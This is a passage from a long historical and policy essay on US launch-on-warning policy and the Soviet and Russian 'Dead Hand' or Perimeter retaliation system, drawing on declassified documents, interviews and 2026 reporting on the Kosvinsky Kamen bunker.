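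- The warning system was not good enough to establish that the ICBMs were under attack, and an enemy would probably attack and disable it.
- The missiles would hit empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets. Odom could not see what this would achieve "beyond provoking a major Soviet response".
- If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the first explosions would destroy many of the American warheads arriving behind them.
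- If word leaked out, the change would look like an admission that the United States was strategically inferior.

The last point directly challenges the deterrent argument. Brown thought that Soviet leaders who knew about the option would see more risk in attacking, while Odom thought they would conclude that the US government no longer trusted its missiles to survive. The National Security Archive thinks it unlikely that the memo went further than Brzezinski.

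In May 1980, Odom and Welch sent Brzezinski the final text of a new presidential directive and recommended that it go to Carter for signature (*Nuclear Employment PD*, 1980). The directive kept the policy of not relying on launch on warning, but ordered planning that would give the president "the option of so launching", especially for vulnerable ICBMs. According to a covering memo to Carter, Brown could refer to the directive in public and private statements meant to complicate Soviet planning.

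In mid-1981 Pentagon analysts found that launch on warning might not work even if a president wanted to use it. In one scenario, with American forces already on full alert, the attacks on the American command system came 3.5 minutes after the first Soviet submarine missile broke the surface. Nobody could assess the warning, decide and send the order in that time. The analysts rated the chance of assured execution "extremely low". If Soviet planners had reached the same conclusion, they would have had little reason to fear a prompt launch in that scenario, however ambiguous American statements were. The finding helped motivate the Reagan administration's spending on better command systems.

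In 1981 President Reagan replaced Carter's directive with *National Security Decision Directive Number 13* (NSDD-13), which kept the policy of not relying on launching nuclear forces "in an irrevocable manner" upon warning of a Soviet missile attack. The same sentence of the directive required the United States to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how it would respond. Reagan did want bombers ready to take off on warning, because he could call them back.

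The National Security Archive reads NSDD-13 as apparently ruling out launch on warning for ICBMs while leaving the launch-under-attack option in the war plan. This distinction is slight, because the two terms were close in American usage. A policy of not relying on launch on warning also leaves a president free to order it. Reagan's text added the word "irrevocable" to Carter's and made uncertainty an explicit aim, but neither president committed himself to launching early or gave up the option. For years the public could not read Reagan's sentence, because government reviewers had removed it from an earlier release of the White House document.

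### Was the president free in practice?

Blair thought the written policy described the system badly. He recalled that in the early 1970s "the whole force and command system were geared to this timing", meaning a rapid launch. That was several years before the option appeared in the SIOP, and shortly after Smith had quoted the defense secretary's hope to the Soviets.

Butler, who commanded the American strategic nuclear forces from 1991 to 1994, told the writer Jonathan Schell in a 1990s interview that practice had departed from official policy. The policy assumed that the United States could absorb the first wave of an attack. But the officers who wrote the war plan had instructions to destroy a set share of the Soviet nuclear forces, and they could not guarantee this with the weapons that would survive an attack. So they built a decision process that pushed the president toward launching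 before the first warhead arrived.

The documents support his account of the planners. Once the plan contained many targets that missiles had to hit quickly, waiting to launch looked like a failure to carry it out. Brown had wanted a small ICBM-only option, but Strategic Air Command persuaded him to accept a much larger one by appealing to the plan's objectives. Odom saw the same danger before the option existed. In *The Targeting Study* (1979), he complained of a "1914" posture, with one big, irreversible war plan that could not serve any conceivable war aim.

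Brzezinski knew that the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to an account by former defense secretary Robert Gates that appears in Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012).

It is less clear that presidents were bound to follow the plan. No president has ever had to decide during a confirmed attack, so nobody knows how many would have followed it. Blair's drills show that the crews were ready to launch quickly, but a president could still have refused to give the order. When Brzezinski received a false report of 250 Soviet missiles in November 1979, he waited for confirmation. He still had a few minutes, so this is weak evidence about what a president would do when time ran out.

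The penalty for waiting was also limited. Schelling's house buyer would lose his $5,000 whatever his reasons for paying more. A president who waited would lose many of the Minuteman missiles, but would still have thousands of warheads on submarines to retaliate with. Blair and Butler make a good case that procedures and timing weighted the decision heavily toward launching, but this falls short of removing the power to stand down.

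According to Butler, the pressure to launch on warning grew out of the effort to meet targeting requirements, and most of it was secret. It therefore does not seem to have been meant to convince the Soviets. Some Soviet officials still believed that the United States would launch on warning. In 1969 Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet specialist on the United States, told an American official that neither side would wait after a warning and that both would simply empty their silos. The posture may therefore have had some deterrent effect even though nobody had declared it.

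### Why nobody can call a missile back

A missile cannot turn round as a bomber can, because it uses up its fuel early in the flight. According to Builder and colleagues, the three main stages of the Minuteman III burn for about three minutes in total, and a small final stage, which steers and releases the warheads, can burn for another 440 seconds. By about ten minutes after launch, the warheads are coasting through space with no engine to change their course. Their owner could then stop them only by disarming or destroying them.

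In the Accidents Agreement of 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy" any weapon of their own that was involved in an accident. Gerard Smith was also the chief American negotiator of this agreement. Frankel pointed out in 1990 that the agreement had not led to any means of destroying an accidentally launched missile in flight. He searched military and contractors' archives and questioned former senior officials, but found no official study of the subject.

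Frankel's own design, which he called a destructive action link, would work in five steps. Sensors detect a launch and send the information to a control center. Somebody with the authority to order launches decides whether to abort. Satellites then relay a coded signal to the missile, and the government tells the country in its path what has happened. Frankel calculated that the satellite transmitter would need no more than 12 watts.

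The usual objection, which had led Strategic Air Command to refuse such devices, was that an enemy might learn the code and trigger them. Frankel first considered whether an enemy could guess the code. A code of 32 ones and zeros has about 4.3 billion possible values, so if the receiver accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy trying codes at random would have about one chance in 43 million of finding the right one.

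Theft was the harder problem, since espionage can never be ruled out. Frankel proposed splitting the codes between several sites and adding a second signal, a "disable code". Once leaders had irrevocably decided to attack, they could send this code to switch off the destruct mechanism. Nobody could switch it on again remotely, so a code stolen by the enemy would be useless. Leaders would be deliberately giving up the power to stand down, but only after making their decision, and to keep the enemy from interfering. Frankel would not have sent the disable code after a launch on warning, when leaders might still discover a mistake.

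Besides secrecy, another difficulty was convincing the target country that the missile was gone. Disarming the warhead by radio would be cheapest, but the target country could not see that it had happened and might retaliate. A government could also fake a conventional explosion. Frankel therefore considered detonating the warhead itself in space at a very low yield, so that satellites could detect the X-rays.

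He thought such a link could make launch on warning more credible. An enemy might doubt that any president would fire irrevocably after a few minutes' thought. A president who could still destroy the missiles after launch would have about 20 more minutes to find out whether the attack was real, and so might be more willing to launch. This reverses the logic of the speeding driver, because here extra control makes the threat easier to believe.

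The link could also be dangerous, because a president might fire missiles as a bluff, planning to destroy them later. Frankel thought this unrealistic, given how cautious leaders had been for forty years. A larger problem may be how quickly the other side would react. If the United States launched on a false alarm, Soviet satellites would detect the missiles within minutes, and Soviet leaders might fire before the Americans discovered their mistake. The link would therefore help most with a single stray missile and least after a mass launch, unless the other side was willing to wait.

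### The posture since the Cold War

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia still kept thousands of warheads ready to launch at each other on a few minutes' notice (Blair 1997). As a presidential candidate in 2000, George W. Bush called the capacity for a quick launch an "unnecessary vestige" of the Cold War and said that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks. Burr noted a year later that Bush could not simply act on this, because since 1996 Congress had barred the executive branch from taking the missiles off alert on its own. Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack in US planning. Neither president changed the posture, and the National Security Archive suggests that they may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

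In 2016 the Union of Concerned Scientists urged the government to take the land-based missiles off high alert and to remove rapid-launch options from its war plans. It argued that this would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch while leaving a strong deterrent. The Biden administration kept both the high alert and the rapid-launch options. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review restated, in milder language, the position of Carter and Reagan that the United States can launch while under attack but does not rely on doing so, because its forces can withstand a first strike. Through 2026 no president has publicly given up the option.

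## How would Soviet retaliation have worked, and what was Perimeter's part in it?

Soviet leaders, like American ones, might have had only minutes to decide what to do about incoming missiles. When an alarm came, their command system allowed them to issue a preliminary command, which made a later launch order technically possible but did not launch anything. They could then wait to see whether anything exploded before deciding whether to launch.

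Little is publicly known about the system. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig, drew on a few unclassified reports, mainly a 1995 book by Blair. Podvig's revised account in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) relies on interviews and a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on the command system.

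### From alarm to launch order

The table follows Podvig's revised account.

| Step | What happens | Who can still stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | Satellites or radars report missiles, and command posts check the report | Warning officers and the General Staff's duty officers, by rejecting the report |
| Conference | A duty officer connects the political and military leaders | The leaders, by not agreeing to act |
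| Preliminary command | The leaders open the channels that could carry a launch order | The leaders, by withholding the launch order |
| Wait for confirmation | The General Staff watches for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil | The leaders or, if they are dead or cut off, perhaps the operators of a reserve command post |
| Launch order | The order goes out to the missile forces | Crews who receive it, by refusing; nobody, where a silo fires without its crew |

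In peacetime the weapons physically could not carry out a launch order, so every launch had to begin with the preliminary command.

The warning system sorted alarms by size, for example "a single target" or "a massive launch". Officers at its command center, and possibly at the air defense forces' center, may have had to confirm an alarm before it reached the General Staff. But a massive-launch alarm may have gone up automatically while they were still checking it. In that case, they could report that it was false but could not withhold it from their superiors.

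The General Staff's duty officer would next set up a conference call over a secure network. Podvig believes it had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. Outsiders don't know exactly whose agreement the procedure required, but Podvig is almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone, as an American president can. The 2001 chapter describes one such safeguard, which required a "missile attack" signal for any launch order. The signal normally came from the warning system. In a Soviet first strike there would be no attack to detect, so the general secretary and the defense minister would have had to order staff to create the signal by hand.

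If the leaders agreed to act, they sent the preliminary command from portable terminals, the Soviet "nuclear suitcases". Podvig thinks they might have done this fairly readily, because the command did not itself launch any missiles. But it also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if the leadership disappeared. The leaders could still decide not to launch, and the reserve post had no authority to act as long as they stayed in contact.

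People lower down could also stop a mistake at this stage. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) retells an incident from Yarynich's book in which the command center of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that ran the land-based missiles, sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness. The others recognised the error.

Once explosions had confirmed the attack, the leaders could order a launch or decide against one. Podvig writes that they might not have answered a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. Hines (1995) found the same uncertainty about small attacks in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews with former Soviet officials. Hines asked Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser on strategic arms in the party's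 Central Committee, how the Politburo would have responded to two or three strikes on remote bases in Siberia. Kataev answered after a long pause, "I just don't know."

The leaders had hardly rehearsed any of this. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, described an exercise in 1972 in which officers told Leonid Brezhnev, the general secretary, that a simulated American attack had killed 80 million Soviet citizens. They then gave him a button to press to authorise retaliation. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked the defense minister several times whether this was definitely an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leadership did not take part in another nuclear exercise through 1990, so the officers went on practising without the people who would make the main decision.

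### Would they have fired on warning?

Blair believed that launch on warning had become central to the Soviet posture, much as he thought it had to the American one. The 2001 chapter, which relied on his work, also called it a main option. Podvig has since moved away from this view and now holds that the Soviet government considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but rejected it in favour of riding out an attack before retaliating.

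Before then, Soviet military planners favoured preemption, meaning a strike on an enemy who seemed about to attack, because an American attack would have landed before their own missiles were ready. Danilevich told Hines that early missiles took five to six hours to fuel and another two or three to fit with warheads. Many commanders had also lived through the German surprise attack of 1941, and the defense minister, Andrei Grechko, said he did not want to wait to be "struck on the head" again.

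The change came out of a quarrel over which missiles to build, which was so bitter that participants called it the "small civil war". In July 1969, senior Soviet leaders met near Yalta to choose between two designs. One carried six warheads but had weak protection, while the other carried four and could better survive an attack. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, argued that this was a choice of strategy and that the country needed forces able to strike back after an attack. Brezhnev put both missiles into production, but Keldysh's side won the argument about strategy.

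Podvig gives several reasons why the Soviet Union did not rely on launch on warning. In the 1970s American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so a large part of the force could expect to survive. Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders, so it could not confirm an attack early. It also did not need many surviving missiles to retaliate. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Some political leaders also disliked the idea of launch on warning. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) cites testimony that Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin "very categorically prohibited" even discussing it.

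In the early 1980s, according to Podvig, the Soviet Union began moving toward launch under attack, which in Soviet usage meant firing after the first explosions. This required missiles that could take off while nuclear weapons were hitting neighboring silos, and the government spent heavily on hardening the missiles.

Some of Hines's witnesses remembered it differently. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, had been responsible for its control systems. He said his main objective was a system "capable of launching as soon as launches were detected", and that he believed he had achieved it. Satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, and radar confirmed the missiles' course about 14 minutes before the first one landed. An order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and the missiles needed 60 seconds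 to get ready. On these figures, leaders who took ten minutes to decide after the radar report could still have launched almost three minutes before the first American missile landed.

Korobushin's 14 minutes also cast doubt on Podvig's argument from geography. On Blair's American timeline, radar confirms an attack 12 to 20 minutes before impact, so the Soviet disadvantage against ICBMs may not have been very large. It was much greater against missiles fired from nearby submarines, or against the Pershing II missiles that the United States deployed in Europe in the 1980s, so a leadership that feared a decapitating strike could not count on having 14 minutes.

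Part of the disagreement comes from a Russian phrase. Hines's witnesses repeatedly used the term *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, or "retaliatory-meeting strike", which Hines treats in some passages as launch on warning and in others as launch under attack. Gennady Khromov, a Soviet official who worked on strategic weapons, told Podvig in an interview that the phrase meant only a strike ordered after the first enemy warheads had landed. Khromov used a separate term, *vstrechnyi udar*, for firing on warning alone. If other officials followed his usage, some of the testimony that seems to support Blair supports Podvig instead.

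That does not fully explain Korobushin's account, because he described the technical steps as well as using the phrase. Viktor Surikov, who had been deputy head of the main missile research institute, also said that the General Staff never really accepted waiting to be hit, because it doubted that the command system would survive. But General Iurii Kirshin, who had worked on strategy in the General Staff, warned Hines that Korobushin knew the technology but not necessarily the secret scenarios behind his orders. Kirshin thought Danilevich was better informed about strategy.

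Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on warning. The testimony is consistent with a military that wanted this ability and probably had it by the mid-1970s, and with political leaders who had not committed to using it. Blair's case is therefore more convincing about what the forces could do than about what their leaders had decided.

Russia's published doctrine now mentions the option. The 2020 version, as Podvig quotes it, reserves the right to use nuclear weapons after receiving "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024 the government added reliable data on a massive launch or take-off of "air and space attack means", which covers aircraft as well as missiles.

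In these texts, Russia claims a right to fire before anything has exploded. They don't oblige anyone to do so or show what the forces would do by default. Podvig suggests that the wording may be meant to make an attacker less certain, which was also Reagan's stated aim in NSDD-13. Podvig thinks the old procedure probably survives because the geography behind it has not changed. That inference is reasonable, but nobody outside the Russian government can check it.

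### The command rockets

If a government waits for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch, the explosions may already have cut the communications it needs to send the order. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a missile specialist who had chaired a scientific committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines that a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. He calculated that after an all-out attack only 2 percent of the surviving silos would be able to launch their missiles, because orders could not reach the rest. Two research institutes had put the figure at 6 and 10 percent.

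Perimeter was a way to send launch orders by radio if the cables were broken. Its command rockets carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. According to Kataev, they stood near the missile fields in concealed silos that were much stronger than the missiles' own and specially protected against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. On receiving an order, a rocket would climb and broadcast the launch command and authorising codes to the missiles below. According to the 2001 chapter, it could transmit for 20 to 50 minutes. The United States had built rockets for a similar purpose.

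Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, described a test on November 13, 1984, which he had pieced together from Russians who designed and operated the system and from American officials. It went in four steps:

1. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a message to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the codes that normally kept lower commands from launching, so the station could now act on its own.
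2. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site.
3. The rocket flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and passed the order on.
4. An SS-18, a heavy Soviet ICBM, left its silo in Kazakhstan and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

American intelligence tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart and seemed unremarkable at the time. The test was good evidence that an order could travel from the General Staff to a missile without using the normal chain of command. It was weaker evidence about who would have given the order in a war, because the General Staff had deliberately started the process.

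Perimeter is usually said to have entered service in 1985, but Kataev was sure that the command missiles were operational by the early 1980s, and Hines dates them to the middle or late 1970s. The earlier dates may refer to a first version of the missiles.

A silo missile that received the broadcast would launch without any action by its crew, which removed one point at which a person could refuse. In an American squadron, two crews have to vote for a launch, whereas a Soviet crew might have learned of the order only when its missile launched. Blair wrote that truck-mounted missiles would also fire automatically. Podvig agrees that later versions of Perimeter could send the order to mobile regiments, submarines and bombers, but he describes automatic firing only for the silos.

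In this account, Perimeter is a communication link that carries a launch order to the missiles, but somebody or something else has to decide to send it. The name Dead Hand often refers to the rockets, but Podvig uses it for the whole arrangement that allows retaliation after the leaders are gone. The arrangement includes the preliminary command, the reserve command posts, the sensors, Perimeter and many other communication links.

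### Acting without the leadership

The reserve command posts were there to give the order if Moscow could not. Some were in aircraft or on trains, and others were underground. The 2001 chapter lists three conditions that had to hold before a post could order a launch by itself:

- The supreme commander had given permission in advance, probably at the same time as the preliminary command.
- Sensors had recorded nuclear explosions on national territory, from seismic shocks and other effects.
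- The equipment had confirmed that it could no longer communicate with the supreme commander. Podvig's later account adds the loss of the General Staff's central command post.

Together these conditions protected against many single faults, such as a false radar alarm or a broken cable, because neither would cause an explosion or shake the ground. A nuclear accident that also cut off Moscow could satisfy the last two conditions, but only the leaders' prior permission would satisfy the first. They would most likely give it in a crisis, when they were most afraid, so the arrangement was most dangerous then.

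The arrangement is also a form of predelegation. Blair pointed out in the same article that American presidents gave some commanders similar authority from the 1950s. He called this the American version of the doomsday machine, relying more on people and less on gadgets.

### How much was automatic?

The accounts agree that people had to give permission beforehand and that, at the last stage, silos could fire without crews. They disagree about the stage in between, when a person or the system must determine that all the conditions are met and release the order to the command rockets. The operation is automated if a person does this, and automatic if the order follows from the conditions with no further human decision.

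Blair described something very close to automatic mode. In his account, devices at the radio station detected the explosions and the loss of contact, and the apparatus then formed the launch order itself. A small team had to be present, but only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". The rockets, up to 600 miles away, recorded the instructions and launched themselves.

Yarynich gave the people in the bunker a larger role, and so did the journalist David Hoffman in *The Dead Hand* (2009). In Hoffman's account, Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic retaliation system, and left the final step to a small crew of duty officers deep underground, who would fire the command rockets if the conditions were met. Podvig also thinks somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, but he says outsiders do not know how much freedom the operators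 of a reserve post would have had. If a crew had firm instructions to launch once three lights came on, the main difference from Blair's small team would be that the crew could disobey.

The original plan for Perimeter, described in the 2001 chapter, would have let the supreme commander switch the system on at the first signs of an attack. If its command post then received no order to stop within a set time, the rockets would launch. Leaders who found that the alarm was false could cancel the launch, and if they were dead, no order would come and the retaliation would go ahead. But the rockets would also have launched if a living leader's cancellation failed to get through, even if there had been no attack. The decision on deployment took into account the chance that the process could not be stopped, and by all indications the Soviet Union never deployed the system in this form.

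Hines's witnesses described a different trigger but contradicted one another about it. Kataev described sensors attached to each command rocket that would fire it when they detected the light, shock, radiation or air pressure of a nuclear strike. A leader in Moscow first had to remove a central block, which he would do only if he expected everyone in charge to be dead soon. Korobushin told Hines in 1992 that such a system existed and needed no one to push a button. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied, "The system is not on"; it was for use only in a crisis.

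Surikov, who said he had helped design the trigger and present it to the military leadership, insisted that nobody ever built it. He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the same man who had told Hines it was operational. Danilevich supported Surikov and said the Soviets had stopped developing automatic triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable.

Hines concluded that the command rockets were very probably deployed and that the trigger had reached the design stage, possibly with tests of a prototype. He thought it unclear whether the Soviets had fully deployed or activated the trigger. Memory alone can't settle the matter, because men who should have known disagreed. Podvig cites better evidence, a 1985 Soviet document whose author complained that a proposal for automatic retaliation in a crisis was getting too little attention. An official would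 hardly have written this if the forces already operated that way.

So the Soviet leadership could have adopted an automatic mode but, on the available evidence, did not. Podvig writes that the logic of the system would allow it. Once leaders had given the preliminary command, circuits could check for an attack and release the order with no one else involved.

### The bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen

In September 2026, the Danish outlet Danwatch and The Sunday Times reported that Russia had brought this system back. Danwatch's article, *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), came from their joint investigation with the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group that did not make this claim. The investigation examined Object 1335, a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The reporters collected more than two million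 Russian military procurement documents from a public database, using scripts and servers in several countries to get around the authorities' attempts to restrict it.

The documents record a very large building project at the site, for which the military bought more than 600 kilometers of electric cable, rock drills and mine ventilation between 2018 and 2024. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) gives further figures from the investigation, including about 20,000 metric tons of steel and at least 24 underground chambers. The main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometers apart. Air filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination suggest that the military expects people to work there during or after an attack.

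The investigators could not tell from cable and steel how a launch order would be given, so they also relied on what Russian officers had published. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who took part in the upgrade, wrote in 2022 that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation on experimental combat duty at the site. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023, after years of trials. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike". The Dossier Center also quoted him as saying that the upgraded system could work "both in automated and in automatic mode".

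Podvig accepted that Russia had completed a significant upgrade but rejected the word "reactivated". "Nothing was ever deactivated," he told The Insider. Danwatch had reported that military analysts believed for decades that the site was dormant. In his reply, Podvig published a translation of a poster, found by the Dossier Center, on the history of the military unit that runs the bunker. The first proposals date from 1975 to 1980. In 1981 engineers measured the conductivity of the rock and found that radio signals could pass through it unusually well, which matters for a command post that has to transmit from inside a mountain. Construction began in 1982 and, according to the poster, continues to this day.

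He also argued that the capability for the automatic mode already existed in the 1980s. His account is closer to Korobushin's than to Surikov's, at least about what the equipment could do. Khalin's statement is still valuable, because a general who worked on the facility has now said publicly that the capability exists. But nothing the investigation published establishes that Russia has switched the automatic mode on, or that it would do so before a crisis.

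Podvig is right that a command system that has run continuously since the Soviet period cannot have returned to service. But Andreyev's account suggests that something new entered service at Kosvinsky Kamen in 2023, and Podvig agrees that the work probably expanded what the bunker can do.

He does not think the choice between the two modes matters much in a reserve command post. If the plan is to launch once certain conditions hold, he sees little difference between an operator deep in a mountain turning a key when a red light comes on and the signal behind the light going straight to the circuit. He worries more about automation earlier in the sequence, when officers assess the warning data and leaders decide on the preliminary command. Machines already do part of that work, and people who follow them without thinking may add little protection.

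Comparing the operator to a circuit is fair as far as information goes, because someone sealed in a mountain and cut off from Moscow has few ways to discover that instruments showing nuclear explosions are wrong. But unlike a circuit, the operator can still hesitate, try another communication line or refuse. The missile divisions that ignored a mistaken preliminary command were also supposed to follow a procedure, and they stopped because the order did not make sense to them.

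## Which of these systems were built to make a threat believable?

A threat can deter only people who know about it, but the Soviet government never told the United States about Perimeter. The journalist Nicholas Thompson said in a 2009 radio interview on the KPBS website that even George Shultz, who was secretary of state when the system entered service, did not learn of it at the time. Yarynich, whom the military assigned in 1984 to perfect the system, later called keeping it secret "utter stupidity," according to David Hoffman, who knew him, in West Hawaii Today (2012). Yarynich gave Blair key details in the early 1990s, and Blair's 1993 article made the system public.

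If Soviet leaders wanted Perimeter as a commitment device, they needed to tell the Americans about it, and they did not. They may have blundered, or they may have wanted it for a purpose that did not depend on what the Americans knew.

### Why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret

Many accounts describe Perimeter as insurance against a decapitation strike on the Soviet leadership. Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009), a political website, that Soviet leaders came to fear such a strike in the late 1970s and that the United States encouraged the fear. In 1980 President Carter signed PD-59, which dealt with launch on warning and also made the Soviet leadership a target. According to Hoffman, Pentagon officials then leaked the plan to target the leadership so that Moscow would know about it. The Kremlin also feared that the Pershing II missiles NATO was preparing to put in West Germany could reach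 Moscow in six to ten minutes.

Soviet records support Hoffman on the Pershings. In the third quarter of 1983 the Military-Industrial Commission, a high-level body for weapons programs, held about twenty meetings on the Pershings and none on the missile defense plan that Reagan had announced in March. Kataev remembered the same anxiety. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews for the Pentagon, records his account that his department treated the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept somebody on duty every night. He said the Pershings could only be aimed at the leaders in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

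These fears cannot have started the project, though. Blair dates the design to the 1970s, and the defense ministry ordered work on the command rockets in 1974, six years before PD-59. The new missiles and the leak may explain why the government wanted the system finished.

Insurance of this kind has some value even if the enemy has never heard of it, because it lets a government carry out the retaliation it has planned. Korobushin seems to have thought of his work this way. When Hines asked him whether Soviet strategists ever used the term "deterrence", he said that the leadership might have had such a concept, but that the military had based its calculations on being able to strike back. A general with that task needed the system to work and had no particular reason to advertise it. Korobushin did see what it meant for American plans, saying that PD-59 "would have been futile" because the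 missiles would have launched even after every leader was dead. But he said this to an American in December 1992, a year after the Soviet Union dissolved.

Thompson gave a different explanation in *Wired* in 2009. Soviet leaders who received an alarm thought they had about ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate before they were killed. The cause might be American missiles or a flock of geese. If they switched on Perimeter, they could wait to find out which it was, because retaliation would follow even if they died. Thompson told his radio interviewer that the system "was built to deter the Soviet Union", meaning that it would keep Soviet leaders from firing too soon.

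Two Russians who spoke to him supported this. Aleksandr Zheleznyakov said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", who would know that revenge was assured whatever happened. Yarynich described a feature that fits that purpose. If the system detected what looked like a nuclear explosion but could still communicate with the General Staff, it would wait for further signs of attack. If none came within a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it would shut down.

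On this account, Perimeter protected Soviet leaders' power to stand down during a crisis. They would have arranged for retaliation after their deaths so that they could risk holding back while they were alive, whereas Schelling's driver gives up control to frighten somebody else. Only the leaders themselves had to believe in the system, so they had no need to tell Washington.

How much they needed such reassurance depends on what the forces would have done without it. If Podvig is right that the Soviet government had already rejected launch on warning by the end of the 1960s, there were fewer hotheads to restrain. If Korobushin is right that he built the forces to launch as soon as they detected an attack, a reason to wait mattered much more. Thompson's explanation also relies on what people connected with the system said some 25 years later, and they had an obvious interest in remembering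 it as a safeguard.

The idea that Perimeter was meant to let Soviet leaders wait before launching is more compatible with the insurance explanation than it first seems. Leaders could wait only because Perimeter would ensure retaliation even if a first strike killed them, so the same equipment served both purposes, whichever the designers thought of first.

Secrecy may also have been a habit. According to Thompson, the Soviet government did not tell even its own arms negotiators about Perimeter, and it may have feared that the Americans would find a way to disable, trick or destroy the system if they knew of it. Hoffman made the same guess but admitted he had no proof. Podvig points out that the Soviet Union never tried to explain any of its basic command procedures to the United States, including the delays and safeguards that might have reassured Americans. Since it concealed even these,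 it probably needed no special reason to conceal Perimeter. Podvig doubts that an explanation would have worked anyway, because Americans were very skeptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

Soviet officials publicly threatened an automatic response that they did not intend to carry out, but they said nothing about the system that could have made the threat more believable. Danilevich said in a 1992 interview that officials from the defense minister down had repeated the threat to answer a single American nuclear weapon with full force, because they wanted Americans to believe that retaliation was inevitable. He called the statements propaganda and said that the leaders would in reality have met to discuss what to do. Thompson's interviewer, Guy Raz, found it odd that the Soviets would build a deterrent and not publicise it, when the United States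 had publicised its missile defense program. Thompson answered that the Soviets thought about deterrence very differently, but this is only partly true, since they did use public threats to deter.

Russian officials have since spoken more openly about Perimeter, and it now works partly as a public threat, whatever its designers intended. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in a newspaper interview that the system was operational. In 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand on social media, and President Trump said in response that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

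### The proposal to warn the enemy

At least one senior Soviet official wanted to use automatic retaliation as a threat. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, wrote an internal paper on making the strategic forces more effective. He complained that nobody was paying enough attention to a proposal that was "extremely important from the military and political point of view". The proposal was for a fully automated system of retaliation that the top command would switch on in a crisis, and he added in brackets "with a notification to the adversary".

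That addition shows that somebody in Moscow saw the need to tell the enemy, and it is the clearest evidence found so far that anyone in the Soviet government reasoned as Schelling did. Podvig presumes that the notification was meant to discourage a decapitating strike.

The proposal was cleverer than a permanent doomsday machine. In peacetime the system would be off, so a false alarm or an earthquake could not trigger it. In a crisis the leaders would switch it on and tell Washington. They could still stand down for as long as they lived, and an American president might suspect that they would lose their nerve and switch it off before it fired. But a successful decapitating strike would kill the people who could do that.

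It also had serious weaknesses. The United States could not have checked whether the system was on, or even whether it existed, so a Soviet government could have sent the notification as a bluff. American leaders could also have taken a notification during a crisis as a sign that war was coming, because a state planning to strike first might also want to secure its retaliation. Any explosion that satisfied the sensors would have been enough, including one that no American leader had ordered.

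Podvig reads the Soviet documents as showing that the idea did not have enough support in the leadership and that the command system never operated in this way. Surikov's testimony suggests who supported the idea and who opposed it. He told Hines that his proposal for an automatic trigger was approved by Iurii Mozzhorin, the director of his institute, and by Oleg Baklanov, whom he remembered as the Central Committee secretary for military industry. According to Hines and colleagues, Akhromeev rejected it after he became chief of the General Staff in September 1984.

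If Surikov's trigger and Belyakov's proposal belonged to the same project, its supporters were in the weapons industry and the party departments that supervised the industry, and its opponents were the officers who would have had to operate it. Nobody has shown that the two were the same project, and it is unclear whether Akhromeev's decision came before or after Belyakov's complaint. Kataev, who described an automatic trigger to Hines as though it were in place, had apparently worked in the department Belyakov headed. If Belyakov was complaining in 1985 that the trigger had been neglected, it is hard to see how Kataev could have been right that it was in place.

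The General Staff had reasons to refuse an automatic mode. According to an interview that Podvig cites, the designers of the Soviet command system had aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. An automatic mode would have made that much harder to achieve. Danilevich, who also thought automatic triggers too dangerous, said the military made retaliation certain enough by protecting part of the arsenal on mobile launchers and submarines and by adding more places that could send the launch order. The General Staff, the Strategic Rocket Forces, the air force, the navy and the army each had a command center that could send it, and the command rockets came last.

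### American ways of surviving decapitation

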